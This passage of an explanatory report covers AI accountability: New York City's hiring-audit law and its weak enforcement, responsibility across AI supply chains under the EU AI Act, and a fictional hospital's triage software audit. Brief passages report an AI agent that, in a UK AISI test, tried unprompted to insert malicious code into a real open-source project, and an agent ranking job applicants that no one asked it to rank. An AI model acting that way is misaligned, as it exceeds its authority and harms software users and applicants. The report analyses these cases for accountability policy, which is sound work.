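Auditors also calculated the impact ratio differently, although the law sets a formula. The ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should not exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the highest rate. Two auditors could therefore get different results from the same data.

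Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, who described how some of these problems arose. Employers had to commission the audits, but vendors often held the data and were reluctant to share them. One auditor called the vendor the only adversary in the process. Some clients did not record race or sex and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. The city prohibits guessing such data in an audit, but one client with no data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the national population is.

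The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor was. Some thought an independent auditor should only check a tool, while others also sold the client advice on improving it. In a few early cases, another department of the employer did the audit, on the theory that this was independent enough. The city has no list of approved auditors, so nobody screens out bad ones in advance.

Several of the auditors interviewed nevertheless saw benefits. One said the audits gave clients a single document about their system and a common language for discussing it. Auditors have an interest in the success of auditing, but their comments are a reason not to dismiss the law as useless. Researchers also used the published figures to find most of the faults described above.

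### How did the city enforce the law?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

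These were potential violations, and one company could account for several. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. The department had chosen the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published an audit, so the review couldn't show how many other companies should have published one.

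The department relied mainly on complaints to find such companies, but DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to 311, the city's information line, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Even if every call had reached the department, applicants would have struggled to make a useful complaint, because the department asks them for the name and type of a tool they may not know exists.

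Wright and colleagues had attributed part of the problem to the law, which they read as giving the department no power to start investigations on its own. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office found that the law did allow such investigations but that the department rarely conducted them. The department had also made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the technical experts available in another city office.

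In its response, the department denied there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it would not research why it received so few complaints or create a process for finding violations without them.

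DLA Piper expected stricter enforcement after the report, as did Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which performs these bias audits. Both firms sell services to worried employers. There is some independent reason to expect a change, because the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, warns of a more aggressive department with more money and staff. The warning is about the department's enforcement in general, so it doesn't show that hiring audits are getting more attention. But more staff would weaken the department's main excuse for waiting for complaints.

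### Which weakness explains the results?

The metric would be inadequate even if the law defined the tools more broadly and every employer complied. The median can hide differences among the top candidates, and a ratio by race and sex cannot reveal discrimination against disabled people. These flaws can make an audit uninformative, but they don't explain why so few employers published one.

The clearest evidence about enforcement comes from the 32 companies, which two public bodies reviewed under the same law with very different results. The law's vague wording may explain some of the difference, for instance over whether an auditor was independent. But the department had not followed its own procedures, so careless review explains at least part of it.

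The evidence cannot show which of the remaining causes explains why each of the 373 employers in the Cornell sample had no published audit. Some presumably used no such software, and others may have reduced its weight to stay outside the law. Some may have misread the definition, and some may have ignored the law because they expected nobody to check, as the model of compliance under uncertainty would predict. A student looking at employers' websites cannot distinguish these cases, but the department could ask an employer which software it uses and how much weight it gives the score.

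The causes also reinforce one another. If the city had enforced the law strictly but kept the same definition, more employers might have given the score less weight to avoid the law. Employers could also have ignored a law covering every scoring tool if the city still relied on phone complaints that were misdirected.

Wright and colleagues would define the covered tools by their output, such as a score or ranking of applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give it. They would also have employers submit audits in a consistent format to a common repository. Both changes would make it easier to recognise a missing audit as a breach, although someone would still have to find out which employers use the tools.

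They also suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio. The published ratio would then matter more, and so would the choice of data used to calculate it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". To prevent this, the city would have to inspect the data behind the ratio, which takes far more work than checking that an employer has published one.

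## Who must answer when many organisations build and run one system?

New York City makes the employer arrange the audit, although the vendor often holds the data that the auditor needs. Many hiring products involve more than these two companies. A vendor may rent a language model from a firm that adapted it from another firm's model, and neither of those firms deals with applicants.

In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers that keep people from answering for harm involving computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. She started from the ordinary idea that a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and acted wrongly in doing so. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the four barriers for machine learning.

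"Many hands" means that so many people contributed to a system that it is hard to find whose mistake caused a harm. In 1996 these contributors were mostly teams of programmers and the makers of the modules they reused. Machine learning adds the people who define the task, select the data, choose between trained models and monitor the result. Bias can enter at any of these steps and grow at a later one. Developers also build on pre-trained models, which are also the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still think that tracing a harm through all these contributions is a solvable technical problem.

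Programmers have long described bugs as a natural hazard of large systems that is nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more believable, because even a good model makes mistakes and experts distrust a model that makes none. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. Its developers can dismiss a missed tumour as one of the errors they had predicted. If accuracy falls after release, they can call that a bug too, even if the cause was careless testing.

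Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet caused the injury but intended nothing. A promised error rate can become a scapegoat in a similar way. If a company's detector misses no more tumours than promised, the company can claim that the system worked as specified, without acknowledging that someone decided 94 per cent was good enough. Cooper and colleagues also count Northpointe's defence of COMPAS as scapegoating, because the company pointed to the conflict between measures of fairness. This is a little harsh because the conflict is real, although it did not determine which measure Northpointe chose.

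Ownership without liability means claiming strong rights over software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Some vendors cite trade secrecy to refuse independent audits. Others blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A hiring vendor could likewise blame the recruiter who trusted its score.

These barriers can be overcome. Many researchers refused to accept discrimination by algorithms as one more unavoidable error and demanded that developers correct it. When many people contribute to a harm, Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a victim gets compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. The law would place this liability on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. An applicant would no longer have to find the engineer at fault, but a court or legislator would still have to decide which company in the chain was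 best able to prevent the harm.

### Five parties to one rejection

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that most work on accountability examines one organisation at a time, while companies increasingly assemble products from services that other companies run. For example, universities have bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's face recognition. Such a product sends data to the service provider's computers and gets a result back. The provider still controls the service after the sale and can change or withdraw it.

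Each company in such a chain usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this knowledge the "accountability horizon". Even a customer that knows who supplied its model may not know how the supplier trained it.

A hypothetical hiring chain has five parties. A developer trains a general language model, and a second company adapts the model to judge CVs. A software vendor builds the adapted model into a product that scores applicants. An employer buys the product and sets a cut-off, and an applicant falls below it. Contracts could change the details, but the division would typically look like this:

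| Party | Relevant information | What it can change | Contact with the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the general model | The general model, for every customer | None |
| Adapting company | Which CVs and ratings it used for the adaptation | The adapted model | None |
| Software vendor | How the product turns the model's output into a score | Scoring, default settings, choice of supplier | Usually none |
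| Employer | The job, the cut-off and the people it rejected | The cut-off, the weight of the score, whether to use the tool | Sends the rejection |
| Applicant | Her own career | Only her application | – |

Suppose the applicant asks why she was rejected. The employer can tell her that she scored 58 and needed 60, but not why she scored 58. The vendor might find that the model lowered her score because of a career break. That could be because the adapting company trained the model on old ratings by recruiters who disliked such breaks. But that company has never heard of this employer, so it has no reason to investigate. Her question would have to pass through three companies to reach someone who could answer it, and each has commercial reasons to say as little as possible.

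Cobbe and colleagues conclude that approaches built on risk management are arguably unsuitable for such chains, because a good risk assessment requires knowledge of both how a system was made and how people use it, and often nobody has both. That conclusion is too strong for the hiring example. The vendor could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break, and it would discover the problem without knowing its cause. To correct the problem, though, it would need the adapting company's help or a different supplier.

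A small vendor may have trouble getting the help it needs from a large model provider. The provider depends very little on any single customer, while the customer's product may not work without the provider. Small customers generally have to accept a standard contract in which the provider disclaims liability. The provider may also update the model regularly, and a small vendor may not be able to test every version. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks must. They admit that this would let providers see only a step or two further along the supply chain.

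### Every part passes, and the whole fails

Say the hiring product has three components. One extracts the text of a CV, another summarises it and the last one scores the summary. Each handles 95 per cent of suitable applicants correctly, which is the pass mark in its own test. If the mistakes are independent and no component corrects an earlier one, the share of suitable applicants whom the whole product handles correctly is:

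0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

The product therefore fails 143 of every 1,000 suitable applicants, although each component's test showed only 50 failures per 1,000. Testing the complete product would reveal this before anybody used it.

Such a test helps less when one component changes afterwards. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that connects AI systems from four vendors. Each system has passed its own assessment. One estimates, before an operation, how likely the patient is to die or suffer a major complication. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and alerts staff if a patient gets worse. To limit false alarms, it is less sensitive for patients the first system rated low-risk.

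The vendor of the risk estimator then updates it with newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Schnurr points out that the ward monitor may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Suppose, for example, that 100 patients get worse on the ward, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of those rated high-risk and 70 per cent of those rated low-risk. The old estimator exaggerated the danger to elderly patients, so the update moves 20 of the 100 from high-risk to low-risk.

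| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 60 | 40 |
| Rated low-risk | 40 | 60 |
| Detected in the high-risk class | 57 | 38 |
| Detected in the low-risk class | 28 | 42 |
| Missed | 15 | 20 |

The estimator has improved at its task, which is to predict deaths and major complications rather than every setback on the ward. The monitor detects the same share of each class as before. Both would still pass their original tests, but the hospital now misses a third more of the patients who get worse.

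Schnurr leaves open who should answer for this. The estimator's vendor improved its product, and the monitor's vendor did not change its own. The hospital connected the two products and is probably the only party that can test them together, but it has no reason to repeat the test unless it knows that the risk classes have changed. It would be sensible to make the estimator's vendor responsible for warning the hospital of such changes and the hospital responsible for repeating the test.

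### How duties move under the AI Act

The AI Act deals with long chains mainly by choosing one organisation as the provider of a high-risk system and giving it most of the duties. That organisation can change. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
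- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

A company that licenses a general chat system and turns it into a tool for ranking CVs would become a provider because it changed the system's purpose. An employer that put its own brand on a vendor's hiring tool would also become a provider, unless a contract left the duties with the vendor. The earlier provider then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system.

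Cobbe and colleagues objected to this kind of transfer in the Commission's original proposal. The company that adapted a system would have had to answer for training and testing that it had not done and could not inspect, while the company that did that work would have had no obligations. They feared that companies unable to comply would pretend to.

The current text partly meets that objection by requiring the first provider to cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider targeted access for testing.

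But a company can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that does so anyway takes on a provider's duties but has no right under this rule to the documents it needs. Schnurr notes that it is unclear where the restriction must appear, or whether the company must also back it up with technical safeguards.

A supplier that forbids high-risk uses may still have a separate duty. Suppliers of models, tools and components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information and access they will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. This duty has no matching opt-out, and Schnurr finds it uncertain which rule prevails when a supplier has forbidden high-risk uses.

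He also finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The provider might therefore owe that company help without knowing about the change.

### What is a "substantial modification"?

The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before release. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The modified system legally counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a company does not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

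Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer also starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the original assessment did not cover these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. He then describes four smaller changes that are harder to classify.

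| Change | Reason to call it substantial | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies | The assessment covered only entry-level jobs | It still ranks outside applicants with the same data and functions |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between groups | The data are of the same kind, and retraining is routine |
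| The retailer alters the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different people make the shortlist | It uses settings that the vendor provided |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy may change considerably | The vendor may have planned for such updates |

If the clothing retailer retrains the software and the change is substantial, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. If the vendor replaces the model, it remains the provider but may need a new assessment.

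Much depends on how broadly the vendor wrote the first assessment. Changes it planned and assessed there do not count if they stay within the limits it set. A vendor could cover all retail jobs and yearly retraining from the start, which gives its customers more freedom. A narrow assessment takes the vendor less work but moves the risk to its customers.

Small changes can also add up. If each of eight updates raised the rate of wrong rejections among older applicants by half a percentage point, the rate would rise by four points in total, even though each update might not look substantial on its own. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic checks of the combined effect and weigh them against the extra work.

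Schnurr also warns the AI Office against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, and large software companies would benefit from a narrow definition. The warning is still reasonable, because a vendor that expects a costly assessment may leave a known fault unfixed. Schnurr wants guidance that lists changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance for medical software does. The AI Office was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

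### General-purpose models

A general-purpose system makes the comparison harder, because it has no initial assessment for one intended purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a chat assistant for all its staff. Recruiters still rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this use changes the assistant's purpose and makes the company a provider. If it does, many ordinary employers may be providers without knowing it. If it doesn't, nobody has a provider's duties for software that may have affected who got the job.

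Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the AI Act does not settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after another company fine-tunes it. The Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines in July 2025. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, the company that adapts a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its duties then cover only the modification. Orrick describes a threshold for the computing power used in the modification, set at one third of that used to train the original model.

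The company that adapts the model in the hiring chain would almost certainly stay below that threshold. Yet its work may matter more to applicants than the original training, because the model learns what a good CV looks like during adaptation. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a change affects the people the model assesses.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It instead pointed developers to its Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that it considers comparable to such standards. The European Parliament's research service notes that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity.

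Article 55 lets developers of the riskiest models "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but Article 40 grants the presumption only to harmonised standards (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). A developer can therefore offer its adherence to the Code only as evidence. Some writers confuse the two provisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, wrongly states that following the Code creates the presumption.

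The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The chapter's chairs wrote it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its Commitment 8 distinguishes four responsibilities for these risks within a company and suggests who should hold each.

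| Responsibility | Task | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners, check their work and conduct risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
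| Assurance | Report to the board on whether the whole process is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This directly addresses the problem of many hands, at least within one company. A head of research who wants to release a model is also responsible for its risks, so she cannot leave them to the safety team. An executive without a stake in the release monitors her decisions. Under the Code, a company that follows all four suggestions, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled this part of the commitment. This presumption applies to the Code and has no legal effect under the AI Act.

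Even this fairly concrete list needs interpretation, since companies may allocate the responsibilities "as suitable" for their structure. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published by the Commission's department for digital policy, focuses on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. It interprets the commitment by its ordinary wording, its place among related laws and its purpose. It also applies the general EU law principles that measures should be proportionate and that a rule should have a practical effect, and turns the result into a detailed checklist.

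How the rule is interpreted can matter, because a company going only by the words "chief risk officer" could give someone that title and no staff. That would defeat the rule's purpose and conflict with another part of Commitment 8, under which the people responsible must get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment's last part asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Possible signs include anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns.

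None of this gives the rejected applicant anyone to ask. Commitment 8 divides responsibility within the developer for systemic risks, such as major accidents or loss of control over AI. Under Commitment 9, on serious incidents, developers must also tell users and the companies that build on their models about any direct channel for reporting incidents. If a developer learns that its model led to a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, it normally has 15 days to send the AI Office a first report, including the chain of events. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool might qualify, but somebody further down the supply chain would first have to notice it and tell the developer.

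### Who answers for an agent?

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps on its own, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages. Suppose a manager asks one to "fill this vacancy by Friday", and it ranks the applicants, although the developer sold it as a general assistant and the manager never asked for a ranking. Schnurr considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to such cases, because it depends on identifying a person who decided to put the system to a high-risk use. He wants the AI Office to clarify how the agent's provider and the organisation using it should share responsibility.

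A person or an organisation has to answer for what an AI agent does, even though blaming the computer is more tempting when it has chosen its own steps. Cooper and colleagues reject blaming the computer because they think such a choice lacks the deliberate intention that moral blame requires. Whether or not that is true of today's agents, nobody can fine one or make it compensate an applicant.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that each party handle the risks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or much more of either than the others have. This includes risks for which it could reasonably develop the ability, so a company can't escape a task by never learning how to do it. In the vacancy example, the developer would have to test whether its agent tends to exceed instructions and warn customers if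 it does. The vendor would answer for the tools it connected to the agent. The employer would answer for the files it let the agent access and for checking the ranking before rejecting anyone.

The principle works less well when the danger comes from several agents together. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Code of Practice covers coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems, which gives developers of the most advanced models a reason to look for them. But if a vendor combines agents from two developers, possibly neither developer has tested the combination. The vendor is then in much the same position as the hospital with its four systems.

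Questions of responsibility can arise before anyone sells an agent's services. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, but the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute was responsible for the test conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes open internet access and disabled safety filters, and Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up tasks without an apparent solution. The agent's developer was responsible for how it had trained the model.

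*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The companies could explain how they trained and tested a model. But if an agent wrongly rejected a job applicant, an authority would also need the employer's record of what its staff told the agent to do and which files they let it use.

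## How can an organisation build accountability while standards are incomplete?

Suppose a public hospital in the EU wants to buy software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The AI Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses, but committees are still drafting most of the standards that would explain what the Act requires. The hospital and its figures are fictional, but its methods already exist. It could divide the decisions like this:

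| Step | Decision | Who signs | Main record | Who can challenge it | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Is software the right remedy, and on what terms? | Chief executive | Impact assessment, contract | Staff and the patients' council | The board refuses or narrows the purchase |
| Testing | Is it good enough for these patients? | Medical director | Audit report, assurance case | An outside reviewer | A delayed or restricted launch |
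| Use | Should this patient wait? | Triage nurse | Log of both rankings | The patient or any doctor on duty | The patient's place in the queue |
| Complaint | What went wrong, and what does the hospital owe? | Chair of the complaints panel | Incident file | The family, in court if necessary | Redress, repair or suspension |
| Update | Should the hospital install it? | Medical director | Comparison of versions | Nurses and the outside reviewer | The hospital keeps the old version |

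### Before the hospital buys

Last year, 90 patients got seriously worse in the waiting room, and the vendor says its software would have spotted them sooner. The board should first find out whether poor ranking was the cause. If nurses had ranked 70 of the 90 correctly but no doctor was free, better ranking could have helped at most 20 patients, and another doctor might be a better use of the money.

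An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system may affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Canadian federal departments must complete one before they automate administrative decisions, using the questionnaire described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The tool's open licence allows anyone to reuse it, but the hospital would have to adapt some questions because triage is a medical decision.

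| Risk area | Maximum score | Hospital's score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 26 |
| Total | 169 | 96 |

The hospital scores 57 per cent of the maximum. The tool has four levels, divided at 25, 50 and 75 per cent, so the hospital is at Level III, "high impact". But a project that earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points for reducing risks gets 15 per cent off its risk score. If the hospital earns 62 of those points rather than 61, its risk score drops from 96 to 81.6, or 48 per cent of the maximum, which moves it from Level III to Level II, "moderate impact".

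That one point can have large consequences. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, decisions at Level III, but not Level II, had to be made by a person, and the head of the department had to approve the system. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, so today's requirements may differ.

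Missing information can also lower the score, because the Canadian instructions tell users to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. If the vendor refused to discuss its training data and the hospital's score fell by 12 risk points as a result, the total would be 84, just under 50 per cent. The hospital can instead assume the worst until the vendor answers. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the officials in charge call the process a work in progress and have already revised its scoring.

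A more basic objection is that the people who fill in the questionnaire may want the software, and nobody independent judges their answers. To address this, Canada requires departments to publish the results and, above Level I, to consult outside experts. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also recommends including people from affected groups where possible. This helps, but the department that wants the system is still responsible for consulting the experts. The hospital could let its patients' council choose the reviewer.

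Publishing information about a system does little by itself to help patients challenge a decision. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register. They found that the register described the technology but obscured the human judgement, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run it, and concluded that it offered "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries rather than the systems, so some departments may have better safeguards than the register shows. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the register is also an early version that officials assembled from existing sources. A useful entry for the hospital's software would state who can overrule a ranking, when the software is least reliable and where to complain.

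There is more argument than evidence about whether impact assessments change decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls them a useful tool in *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, but it reached that judgement after helping to run a trial of them with the NHS AI Lab in British health care. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, draw on a community assessment of cameras with image-recognition software in San José, California, and ask who pays for such work and how organisations respond to the evidence. The hospital's board can partly settle how it will respond by recording in advance which findings would make it cancel the purchase.

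### What the contract should secure

The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, which it can model on Canada's directive. Under the directive, a department that licenses proprietary software must receive every released version and keep the right to test the software, or authorise outsiders to test it, for an audit, investigation or court case. The hospital should also require 30 days' notice of updates, access to logs and help investigating complaints.

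The hospital also needs the vendor's model card and a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected, whom it covers and what it is suitable for. For triage, it should ask how the vendor decided which past patients counted as "urgent". If the label meant "admitted to intensive care", the model may have learned to overlook people who needed a doctor quickly but could go home the same day.

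The vendor cannot document what happens after delivery. The US telecommunications agency NTIA quotes a suggestion that users of AI systems record what they deployed, what had changed since development and what problems they encountered. The hospital's own settings belong in this record.

These documents become much more useful when an investigator can connect them. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines traceability as the ability to establish how a system worked, and how and why people created it, in a way that explains its behaviour. In the hospital, each log entry would contain the patient's visit number, the software's input data, version, settings and ranking, and the nurse's decision. An investigator could use the version number to find the test report, and the report to find the person who approved the launch.

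*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar goal of reconstructing what produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but an automatic log won't record why the medical director accepted a weak test result. Kroll also found gaps between what traceability requires and what the available tools provide, so the hospital can't rely on a logging product alone.

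A large vendor may refuse these terms. Hospitals that buy together have a better chance of getting them, but if every vendor refuses, a hospital must either buy a product it cannot properly investigate or go without.

### Testing it on the hospital's own patients

The hospital asks internal auditors from outside the emergency department to examine the software. They follow SMACTR, an internal audit framework named after its five stages. Researchers, mostly at Google, published it in 2020.

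1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the software is for, whom it could harm and which principles it should respect.
2. **Mapping.** They list the people and systems involved and interview staff. They also begin a failure analysis, which ranks possible failures by likelihood and severity.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the model card, datasheet, contract and design records, and note what is missing.
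4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures that worry them most and measure performance for different groups.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the original aims and agree on repairs with the technical team, or recommend abandoning the project.

For the main test, the software ranks patients for eight weeks without anyone in the emergency department seeing the results. Afterwards, a panel of doctors reads the files of all 8,000 patients and decides that 400 needed urgent care. The nurses and the software each marked about 1,000 patients as urgent, so neither gained an advantage by flagging more people.

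| | All ages | 80 or under | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed urgent care | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| Nurses found | 352 (88%) | 301 (89%) | 51 (85%) |
| Software found | 368 (92%) | 323 (95%) | 45 (75%) |

Before the test, the medical director required the software to find at least as many urgent patients as the nurses did in every age group. The vendor could fairly advertise that its software beat the nurses overall, but the software did not meet her condition for patients over 80. Six patients are few enough for chance to explain the difference, but she had decided that doubt should count against the software, so she approved it only for patients aged 80 or under.

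If she had chosen the condition afterwards, she could have picked one that the software passed. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that audits without clear criteria can give false assurance and even excuse the harms they should prevent. It cites a privacy assessment suggesting that Google complied perfectly, although court rulings in the same period suggested that the company had broken wiretapping laws. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals instead of the external criteria that a proper audit uses.

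Independent auditors don't solve this problem on their own. Facebook, now Meta, hired outsiders to audit its civil rights record, and in July 2020 they published a scathing 89-page report. The company promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and the German Marshall Fund points out that nothing could force it to adopt them. New York's hiring law prescribed a ratio and still produced audits of doubtful value.

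The hospital can set its criteria early, publish them, and commit to not launching the system if it fails them. This makes false assurance harder to give, but the hospital still chose its own criteria. An outside reviewer can object that the nurses' performance is too low a bar, since they missed 48 urgent patients.

#### The assurance case

The auditors then write an assurance case, a document that links a claim about safety to the argument and evidence for it. Engineers have long used such documents for railways and nuclear plants. The hospital's main claim is that, for patients aged 80 or under, using the software is at least as safe as triage by nurses alone. The argument has three parts, each with its own evidence:

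- The software finds more urgent patients in this age group. The evidence is the eight-week test.
- Nurses can correct its mistakes. The evidence is an exercise with deliberately wrong rankings.
- It never ranks anyone over 80. The evidence is a picture of the settings screen.

This form helps a critic find weak points. For example, the settings screen is weak evidence because it shows the age limit but not what happens if the software has the wrong age. But an assurance case can look more rigorous than it is, since a tidy argument may rest on an unstated assumption.

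#### Can a small hospital afford this?

At five minutes per file, the panel of doctors needs about 667 hours, or four months of full-time work for one person. It could instead read only the 1,200 files that the nurses or the software marked as urgent, plus a random 500 of the others. That would take about 142 hours, but the hospital would have only a rough estimate of how many urgent patients the nurses and the software had both missed.

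Hospitals that use the same product can share most of this work, though each would still have to check its own staffing and patients. After Dutch public bodies piloted an assessment of fundamental rights, a report by the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended better coordination between organisations, especially municipalities that use the same algorithms. It also found a need to clarify how the assessment relates to others that these organisations might have to do.

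Online self-check tools are cheaper but less dependable. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) ran six scenarios through eight questionnaires and compared the 48 resulting reports. The reports varied substantially in length, and some covered one aspect of compliance in depth but offered too little on others. A small hospital could use such a tool to prepare questions for a lawyer, but a report's length isn't evidence that it is complete.

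Many American hospitals already do some testing. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 62.6 per cent of hospitals using machine learning in 2023 reported checking the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 45 per cent checked for bias. In 2024 the figures were 70.7 and 56.9 per cent, and 58.1 per cent monitored models after introducing them. This is good evidence that hospitals can act before standards are complete. But the hospitals reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show how good the checks were or whether patients benefited.

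### How to record a choice under a vague term

The AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight of the software to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", but it does not specify how much is necessary. The hospital has to interpret the requirement, and it should write down its reasons before anyone challenges its interpretation.

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Term | "Necessary competence, training and authority" |
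| Reading adopted | A nurse with two years of triage experience and a day's training ranks the patient before seeing the software's ranking. She can overrule the software without permission. |
| Alternatives rejected | *A doctor approves every ranking.* This would add six minutes per patient. *The nurse sees the software's ranking first.* This is faster, but nurses corrected fewer errors. |
| Evidence | Twenty nurses each handled 40 old cases, 10 of them with a deliberately wrong ranking. The ten who ranked first corrected 82 of 100 errors. The ten who saw the software's ranking first corrected 61. |
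| Known weakness | The exercise took place in a quiet room during the day. |
| Signed by | Medical director and head nurse |
| Review after | A serious incident, an update, new official guidance or a harmonised standard on oversight; in any case within 12 months |

An authority can still reject this reading, for example by deciding that two years of experience is too little or that the exercise should have included a night shift. But the entry gives the authority a specific decision to question and shows what the hospital knew at the time. It also records when the hospital should reconsider, so that a temporary answer doesn't become permanent because people forgot it.

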